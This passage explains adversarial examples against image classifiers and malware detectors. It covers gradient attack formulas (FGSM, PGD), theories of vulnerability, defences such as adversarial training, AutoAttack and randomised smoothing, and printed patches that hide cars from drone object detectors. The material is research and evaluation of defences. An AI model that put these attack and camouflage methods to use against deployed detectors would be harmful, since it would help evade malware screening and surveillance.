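J is the training loss, θ is the network's weights, and y is the correct label. During training, a developer computes how J depends on the weights and adjusts them to lower J. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how J depends on the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise J. Software for training networks already does almost all of this calculation. The method is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on such a classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent with changes of 0.25 per pixel.

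In a network, one large step can overshoot. Suppose darkening a certain pixel lowers the score of the correct class for the first 0.02 but raises it after that. A single step of 0.05 goes too far, while a series of smaller steps can turn back. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the iterated version in 2016. Its usual form today is projected gradient descent (PGD):

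x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))).

The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step and changes each pixel's value by a small amount η. The operation Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

### Are networks too linear?

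Szegedy and colleagues suspected that networks were too irregular, and that adversarial examples might occupy tiny pockets scattered everywhere among normal images, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. Developers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, so networks should inherit the weakness of linear classifiers.

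Several results support the linear explanation. A single gradient step often changes the label, which would rarely happen if the score changed erratically. When the researchers moved a digit further in the attack direction, the wrong labels stayed the same over long stretches, which suggests that the errors aren't confined to tiny pockets. They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose score falls off with distance from stored patterns and is therefore far from linear. It misclassified 55.4 percent of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in these errors was only 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on clean digits. However, simple RBF networks generalise poorly, and the researchers couldn't train deeper ones that both resisted attack and fitted the training data.

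The evidence against the theory has grown since. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that iterated attacks beat single-step ones, which wouldn't happen if networks were linear around each image. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow different linear formulas in different regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every point where the formula changes along the straight line from an image to its attacked version. The image and its attacked version lay in different linear regions, and the networks were less linear in the attack direction than in other directions.

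That refutes the strict version of the theory. But a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, and gradient attacks only require the slope to remain a useful guide for a short distance. This weaker claim has some mathematical support. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step produces adversarial examples for fully connected networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is related theoretical work on convolutional networks, the type that includes AlexNet. Random weights contain no information from training data, so at least some of the vulnerability does not depend on what a network has learned.

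### Is high dimension to blame?

According to another family of theories, adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier when inputs have many dimensions. All possible images of 784 pixels can be treated as points in a cube with 784 dimensions. Two images drawn at random are about 11 apart, but if a flat boundary cuts the cube in half, 95 percent of images lie within 0.6 of it. Adding pixels increases the distance between images but not their distance to the boundary. For certain kinds of data, theorems show that a boundary of any shape must pass close to a large share of the inputs.

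If these theorems applied to photographs, nobody could build a robust classifier for them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that developers have trained reasonably robust ones. Human vision is another counterexample. Photographs also don't fill the cube of possible pixel values, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and objects have regular shapes. Even where the theorems apply, they explain only why adversarial examples are common, not why one gradient step is enough to find them.

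Salvatore and colleagues think that the dimension that matters is that of the region a network assigns to a class. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, each described by 3,072 numbers. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient until a network was 90 percent confident that it saw, for example, a cat. After collecting many such images, they measured how many independent directions the images varied in, using the participation ratio

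d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance in direction i. If the images vary equally in every direction, d is 3,072, and if they vary in only one, it is 1. Real photographs of one class gave about 10, but the images that an ordinary network accepted gave about 3,060. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in almost every direction, so hardly any image can be far from it. In a simplified model with an ellipsoid for the region, the average squared distance from a random image fell from about 500 to 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose from very low to 3,072.

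Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. The regions in the most robust networks still had around 250 dimensions, and only the classes with the lowest-dimensional regions produced a few images that people could recognise.

High dimension is less clearly the cause. Each collected image started as random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions. If small changes are enough to make a network confident, the images remain almost pure noise and their measured dimension is automatically high. In that case, the measurement may partly reflect how easy the network is to fool.

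### Would more data help?

Networks may be vulnerable because they are trained on too few examples. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple case in which two classes follow normal distributions in d dimensions. One example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with √d. Weights learned from one example mix the true pattern with that example's noise. As with the coin tosses above, the noise in the weights mostly cancels out on clean inputs, but an attacker pushes every pixel against its weight, whether that weight comes from the pattern or the noise.

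In a related theory, Tanay and Griffin attribute this vulnerability to overfitting. Training examples hardly vary in some directions, so they barely constrain the boundary's angle in those directions, and the boundary may tilt until it passes very close to the examples.

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained on different images, which suggests that they don't come mainly from the peculiarities of one training set. The peculiarities of individual networks don't seem to explain them either. Averaging several networks should cancel those peculiarities, but when Goodfellow and colleagues averaged 12, the error rate under attack was still 91.1 percent. It was 87.9 percent when they designed the attack for only one of the 12.

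More data also failed to protect MalConv, whose largest version was the easiest to evade with a gradient-based attack. Extra data help when developers combine them with adversarial training, as Schmidt's analysis would suggest. Ordinary training does not optimize for robustness, even with additional examples.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues propose that classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that people can't see. Their definition covers any number that can be computed from an image. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image:

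E[min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Suppose the shape of an animal's ears gives a value of +1 or −1 and identifies the species 90 percent of the time. A faint texture in its fur gives +0.1 or −0.1 and is right 99 percent of the time. A developer who wants accuracy will prefer a classifier that uses the texture. If an attacker can change either value by 0.2, the texture classifier's accuracy drops to almost zero, while the ear classifier still gets 90 percent right.

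To test whether such features exist in real photographs, the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. They then altered each training image slightly so that this network mislabeled it, and saved the image with the wrong label. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but now have the label "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment with a reduced version of ImageNet containing nine groups of animals. The table shows the new networks' accuracy.

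| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. In the last row, every dog might have been labeled "cat" and every cat "deer", so a network that learned from visible shapes would have called dogs cats and failed the test. Since the network got 43.7 percent right, it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes, and those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

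In the opposite experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* proposes instead that the new network simply copies the old one from its recorded answers. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be copying weights. It could copy the features the old network uses, but test accuracy would be high only if those features were useful on real photographs, which is what Ilyas and colleagues hypothesize.

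Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) shows a clearer limit to the theory. He constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. These examples exploit faults in a particular network rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds of example exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment and treats the faults, which it calls "adversarial bugs", as a separate class that the original theory leaves out. Useful features also can't explain why networks with random weights are vulnerable.

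One possible mechanism is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, a layer with two dimensions can store three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Lowering the second and third by 0.4 each then raises the reading of the first by 0.4, although nothing in the image related to the first has changed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) shows in small artificial networks that changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and that changing robustness changes the amount of superposition. It suggests that adversarial changes look like noise because they alter many unrelated features whose directions overlap with the target's.

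*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it. The superposition theory is also compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers had chosen which features were robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust features, which left fewer features to hold in superposition.

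Salvatore and colleagues write that the field still has no consensus on the cause. Researchers disagree partly because the theories answer different questions. The linear argument explains how tiny changes can add up to a large effect, even if real networks are only roughly linear. It doesn't explain why training puts so much weight on patterns that mean nothing to people. The relabelling experiment is the strongest evidence so far on that question.

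### Why attacks transfer

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They then altered test digits until A misclassified all of them. The table shows the error rates of all three networks.

| Change to the digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
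|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for A, average size 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change that fooled A had little effect on C, but a larger change in the same direction often fooled C. Enlarged changes computed for C transferred less well, fooling A 27 percent of the time.

The linear example shows why size matters so much. Suppose the attacker computes the change on a surrogate whose weights have the same signs as the target's on 60 percent of the pixels. The change pushes the target's score the right way on those pixels and the wrong way on the other 40 percent. The net effect is 20 percent of the full one, so a change of 0.051 per pixel lowers the score by 0.4 instead of 2. The attacker needs 0.255 per pixel to reach the boundary, but the change is still more than five times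 as effective as random noise. A surrogate can therefore be useful even if it is only slightly more similar to the target than it would be by chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave those images to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The rate was 54.3 percent for the deep network and the RBF network. The linear hypothesis therefore explains much, but not all, of why attacks on one model also fool others.

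Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the similarity arises because networks trained on similar data find the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on relabelled images made with one original network. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but Nakkiran's examples fit the pattern, since they don't transfer and a new network learns nothing from them. Superposition could also contribute if similar data lead networks to arrange their overlapping features in similar ways.

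Attacks do not always transfer between models trained on similar tasks. Two copies of MalConv trained on different collections of programs shared almost no weaknesses, perhaps because they had learned to detect different byte sequences.

### Malware detectors, SVMs and decision trees

The linear derivation holds exactly for linear SVMs and for DREBIN, the Android detector, but here the attacker is limited by the number of features added. An app either has a feature or lacks it, so the attacker can't change each feature by a tiny amount. Adding k features lowers the score by at most the combined magnitude of the k most negative weights among the features the app lacks. Evasion then depends on a few large weights instead of hundreds of small ones, a weakness that Sec-SVM was meant to reduce.

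For SVMs with an RBF kernel, the linear argument works only over short distances, because the score flattens out far from the training examples. The RBF network's low confidence on attacked digits suggests that an RBF-based detector could flag unfamiliar inputs as doubtful. In practice, however, Hidost's RBF kernel did not protect it.

Neural networks that read raw bytes, such as MalConv, are closer to image classifiers, except that an attacker can't move a byte a small step along the gradient.

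Decision trees, such as those in the EMBER model, have no useful gradient, so the fast gradient sign method can't work on them. Small changes can still cross their decision boundary, because one extra font in a PDF may be enough to flip the votes of many trees. Kiribuchi and colleagues catalogue attacks on decision trees, logistic regression (a linear method) and neural networks.

The idea of non-robust features carries over most easily, because it is defined relative to the changes an attacker is allowed to make. The font count in PDFrate helped to identify malware in ordinary files, but an attacker could raise it freely. That makes it a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, even though people can see and understand it. Their relabelling experiment used only images, so it does not show whether invisible predictive patterns play the same part in malware detection.

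### Vision-language models

Networks that learn from captions instead of a fixed list of classes might recognize images more as people do. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how well the lists match. A perfect match scores 1, but ordinary photographs score about 0.3 with a short caption such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25.

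The researchers started from noise and followed the gradient until CLIP's score for the match between image and text reached 0.6. This worked as well for a string of random letters as it did for "a photo of a bedroom". The resulting images all looked like noise to people, but their scores were much higher than those of typical photographs paired with their own text. The images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Stanislav Fort, one of the researchers, had already found adversarial examples for CLIP in 2021.

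Learning from captions on a very large scale therefore did not remove the property. However, CLIP dates from 2021, and Salvatore and colleagues did not test the commercial vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. It would be surprising if those models were immune, but one can't tell from the CLIP experiments how large a change would fool them.

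## How far defences have come

Researchers usually compare defences for image classifiers on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. The attacker knows the whole model and may change each of a photograph's 3,072 colour values by up to 8/255, about 3 percent of the full range. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this test, an ordinary network gets 94.78 percent of the unaltered photographs right and none of the attacked ones. The best defended network gets 73.71 percent right under attack.

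### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the loss that remains after an attacker has done the most damage the budget allows:

min over θ of E[max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

E is the average over training images x with labels y, and a permitted δ changes no number in the image by more than 8/255. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is adversarial training on the attacked images.

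For a linear classifier, the maximum loss an attacker can cause can be calculated without a search. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can lower the score of a correctly classified image by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yf(x)) becomes max(0, 1 − yf(x) + ε‖w‖₁). Training can then reduce the loss by shrinking the weights of features that add less to the score than an attacker can subtract by altering them.

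For a neural network, the developer has to search for a strong attack on each training image. The search starts at a random point within the budget and takes several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255. The developer then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss on the attacked images. The next batch needs a fresh attack because the network has changed.

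Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies holding the attacked images fixed during the adjustment. If they are the worst ones, a small step that lowers the loss on them also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold, partly because PGD finds the worst images only approximately. To check how well PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, so other gradient attacks probably wouldn't find much worse images, although isolated exceptions could exist.

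The adversarially trained network classified 87.3 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design with ordinary training. It classified 45.8 percent correctly when the photographs were attacked with 20 steps of PGD. Small networks failed under adversarial training and gave every image the same label. Adversarial training requires more capacity because a boundary that must stay clear of a whole box around each example is more complicated than one that only separates points.

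Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that using a ten-step attack makes each training step require nine times as much computation. Training with single-step attacks requires less but can fail without warning. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with the fast gradient sign method at a perturbation budget of 12/255 classified 80 percent of ordinary images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Two modified single-step methods classified 30 and 32 percent of the attacked images correctly.

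### The price in ordinary accuracy

Robust classifiers can be expected to lose some ordinary accuracy if they must ignore useful but fragile patterns. In the earlier animal example, adversarial training would favour ear shape over the fragile fur texture and lower ordinary accuracy by nine points.

Bunzel (2026) complains that papers on defences rarely compare their models with ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* makes that comparison for 186 adversarially trained models. On the standard CIFAR-10 test, they scored 7.6 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 gap was 14 points when Bunzel counted only exact matches of design.

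The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models do better, with an average accuracy of 93.65 percent on unattacked images. But the best ordinary model reaches 99.5 percent, so one of the robust ten would typically make more than twelve times as many errors on such images.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences looked at least as strong as adversarial training until researchers attacked them properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker but left the decision boundary close to the images. The neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiments had seemed robust for much the same reason.

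Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to one of 16 levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel rarely changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original, the attacker can run the image through the rounding and the network as usual, then compute the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough to guide the attack over many steps.

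Some of the defences altered each image at random, so the gradient changed from one run to the next. The researchers attacked these by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Other defences cleaned the image through a long chain of calculations in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The researchers attacked these by searching only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged.

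The new attacks stayed within each defence's perturbation budget and cut the accuracy of six defences to between 0 and 9 percent. The seventh, which protected an MNIST digit classifier, kept 55 percent accuracy. These figures are for the defences alone, though some of the designers had combined theirs with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient, kept 47 percent.

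An adaptive evaluation tests a defence with an attack designed for that defence. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of a hidden gradient. For example, a single-step attack may beat an iterated one, or an attacker who can change an image without limit may still fail on some images, even though they could replace the whole picture. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case.

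### AutoAttack

An adaptive evaluation takes expertise, and its result depends on who carries it out. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, which anyone can run on a new defence without tuning (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020).

Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and a poorly chosen size can make a network look robust. The improved versions start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, returning each time to the best point found so far.

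The usual training loss causes another problem, because its gradient almost vanishes when the network is very confident. A developer can create that confidence without changing a single answer by multiplying all the class scores by 100. One of the PGD versions avoids this by raising a ratio of score differences instead:

−(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

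If the correct class scores 5 and its closest rivals score 3 and 1, the ratio is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the attacker still has a slope to follow. AutoAttack uses a variant of this ratio to target nine wrong classes in turn.

FAB, another of the four attacks, looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the classifier's decision boundary. Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help, making up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

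Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89 percent accuracy against PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss but 0 percent against PGD with the difference of logits ratio loss. Robust accuracy for the tested version of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47 to 44 percent.

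*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test, although its creators, Croce and Hein, recommended it only as a minimum. Salvatore and colleagues note that any robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper limit, because a stronger attack may exist. RobustBench therefore ranks models by their lowest score under any known attack. The entry MeanSparse scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.10 percent under an attack adapted to it. Another entry fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent.

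### Results since 2017

The table shows selected RobustBench entries for the standard CIFAR-10 test.

| Year | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million computer-generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
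| 2024 | 300 million computer-generated images and a still larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first three years and by 8 in the next four. The 2024 network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues was still in first place in April 2026.

The same team estimated how much further scale could take the method. They trained networks of eight sizes on different numbers of generated images and fitted a formula to the results. For images of perfect quality, it reduces to

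loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The record network took a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation over nearly nine orders of magnitude is shaky, but the slow progress on the leaderboard also suggests that larger networks and datasets will not solve the problem on their own.

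### Human performance on the test

Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network had misclassified, and on average they classified about 64 percent correctly. If people also recognised all the photographs the network got right, human accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling.

With help from GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged that 727 of the photographs no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39 percent of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, so the attack had in effect changed the correct answer. Without the 727 photographs, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49 percent and estimated human accuracy to 96.46 percent. The usual score therefore somewhat overstates the gap between networks and humans.

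Three researchers are a very small, non-independent sample. The comparison also favours people, because the attack targeted the network, not them. A newer study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), tested six people on photographs covered with geometric masks, and their accuracy stayed above 93 percent at every level of difficulty. The study used a different attack and different photographs, so its result can't replace the 90 percent estimate.

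A robust network doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 leading robust ImageNet models with human judgements. The models agreed with people 61 to 73 percent of the time. A model as consistent with people as people are with one another would have reached at least 86 percent. The more robust models did not agree with people more often.

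### Randomised smoothing

Testing a classifier with attacks can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that it is safe. Certified defences can prove that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, will alter the classifier's answer. For the standard limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images, RobustBench lists a small network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent, but it classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly.

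Randomised smoothing can certify networks of any size. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the leading class has a probability of at least p under this noise, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

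R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixels, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst case, which is the underlying classifier that a given change would hurt most. That classifier is linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. If its leading class has probability p under the noise, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. In the example, moving the image 0.3 towards the boundary lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.75, and moving it 0.64 lowers it to one half, where the answer can flip. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the proof doesn't depend on what is inside the network.

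Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates a lower bound from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. This requires running the network 1,000 times for each image.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49 percent of photographs at a radius of 0.5 and for 12 percent at a radius of 3. The larger radius required more noise, which hid more of the picture and lowered the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy from 67 percent to 44 percent.

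The certificate covers changes up to a certain total length, while the standard CIFAR-10 test limits the change to each number in the image. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, which a certified radius of 0.64 doesn't cover. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly across the image is just under 3/255 per number. Cohen and colleagues prove that the class probabilities alone can't support a larger guarantee with this kind of noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes, along with several negative results.

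A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. A classifier trained on poisoned data can receive equally valid certificates, so smoothing does not replace data sanitisation.

### Detectors, ensembles and query limits

A system could try to detect and reject attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. One of the nine papers from 2018 proposed a detection method, but Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 5 percent on a classifier that used it. Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten other detection methods in 2017. An attacker who knows about a detector can alter an image to lower the detector's score while also fooling the classifier.

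*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites criticism that the changes AutoAttack makes to images are easy to detect. But AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, so detecting its images is weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who tries to evade it. Detection may still be useful against attackers who don't know a detector is in use.

Ensembles have mostly shifted the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. RobustBench lists two that pair an ordinary network with a robust one. Both reach about 95.2 percent ordinary accuracy, with robust accuracy of 69.7 and 68.1 percent. A single network of the same design as their robust members, also trained with 50 million generated images, has 93.25 percent ordinary accuracy and 70.69 percent robust accuracy.

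Researchers disagree about the robustness of another ensemble, which combines one network's predictions at several resolutions. An attack reportedly brought its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 close to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) objects that this attack went well beyond the 8/255 budget, and gives a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20 percent for attacks within that budget. Even if the objection is correct, that figure is lower than the 32 percent average for the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models in Bunzel's comparison.

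Limits on queries can stop some black-box attacks. Square Attack used up to 5,000 queries per image to reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 87 to 53 percent, and a strict limit would make that search much harder. In some settings the limit would have to be very low, since 30 verdicts per file were enough to get most altered malware past the EMBER model.

An attacker with a surrogate needs no queries. Mądry and colleagues' network still classified 86 percent of images correctly when the attacker used PGD on an ordinary surrogate, but 64 percent when the surrogate was a second adversarially trained copy. Query limits therefore add useful protection to a robust network, but less if the attacker can train a similar one.

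### Protection against other changes

Adversarial training prepares a network for the changes the developer chose. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker went slightly beyond that limit. The winning Android detector of 2025 likewise lost much of its protection when the attacker could alter 100 features instead of 25.

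How a change is spread across an image matters as well as its size. Raising one number in a CIFAR-10 photograph from 0 to 1 is a change of length 1, shorter than the 1.74 that the standard test allows. But it is 32 times the limit for a single number, so training within that limit never includes it. Athalye and colleagues caution that training under a per-pixel limit gives only limited robustness to other kinds of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under three measures of size and reports failures that a test with one measure would have missed.

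Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network also resisted changes limited by total length, but they tested this only with PGD. Croce and Hein later found that Square Attack, which uses no gradient, was usually the strongest of their attacks on MNIST. The network may therefore have seemed resistant partly because PGD failed to find changes that would fool it.

A robust accuracy of 73.71 percent against changes of at most 8/255 per pixel does not measure how well a classifier would handle a sticker or a coat of paint, which can change some pixels completely and leave the rest unchanged.

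## Disguising vehicles from image recognition

An attacker in a CIFAR-10 test edits the image file itself, but someone hiding a truck from a drone has to repaint the truck, cover part of it or put something next to it. The drone's camera then produces the pixels, so the attacker can't decide exactly what the classifier receives.

### From the screen to the camera

A pattern designed on a computer changes several times before it reaches a classifier. A printer reproduces only some of its colours. Sun and shade alter its brightness, the camera's angle skews it, and distance shrinks it. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a sheet measuring 1.2 by 0.84 metres fills about 12 by 8 pixels, and detail finer than a pixel is lost.

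Early adversarial attacks became less effective when carried out physically. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* that Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that the attack had weakened. Lu and colleagues found the same when they varied the camera's angle and distance.

Athalye and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2017, called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the pattern P that minimises

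E[s(t(x, P))],

where x is a scene, t is a randomly chosen set of viewing conditions, s is the model's confidence in the correct answer, and E is the average over many scenes and conditions. In practice, software pastes the pattern into many images at different sizes, angles and brightnesses. It then follows the gradient of the average score to adjust the pattern.

Suppose a detector gives an undisguised truck a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.1 from directly overhead but only to 0.8 from the side. Pattern B lowers it to 0.4 from both. An attacker who considers only the overhead view will pick A, and a drone will detect the truck from the side. An attacker who averages the scores over both views will get 0.45 for A and 0.4 for B, and so will pick B, which hides the truck from both. As with adversarial training, the protection covers only the conditions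 included in the simulation.

### Patches on and around cars

Drones and satellites usually need an object detector, a model that finds objects in an image, draws a box round each and names its class. Many of the experiments use YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. For each candidate box, it computes an objectness score, its confidence that the box contains any object. If an attacker can push this score below the reporting threshold, the detector does not report the vehicle.

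*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposed laying patches on aircraft and other equipment too large for camouflage nets. A patch could hide a whole object while covering only a small part of it. But as Du and colleagues point out, the TNO team tested this only by editing images.

Du and colleagues then took printed patches outdoors. They trained YOLOv3 further on about 20,000 overhead images from a public dataset, Cars Overhead with Context, and assumed an attacker who knew everything about the resulting detector. For each of two places, a side street and a car park, they computed a patch P that made the following sum as small as possible across several hundred photographs:

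highest objectness score in the image + 0.01 × NPS(P) + 2.5 × TV(P).

The non-printability score (NPS) rises as the patch's colours get further from those a printer can reproduce. The total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth patterns. During the search, the software varied the patch's size, brightness and contrast, added noise, and rotated it by up to 20 degrees.

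One design was a single sheet for the car's roof, 1.19 by 0.84 metres. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so that a driver could park inside the pattern. The researchers filmed three cars with these patches from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres above the street and from a drone 60 metres above the car park.

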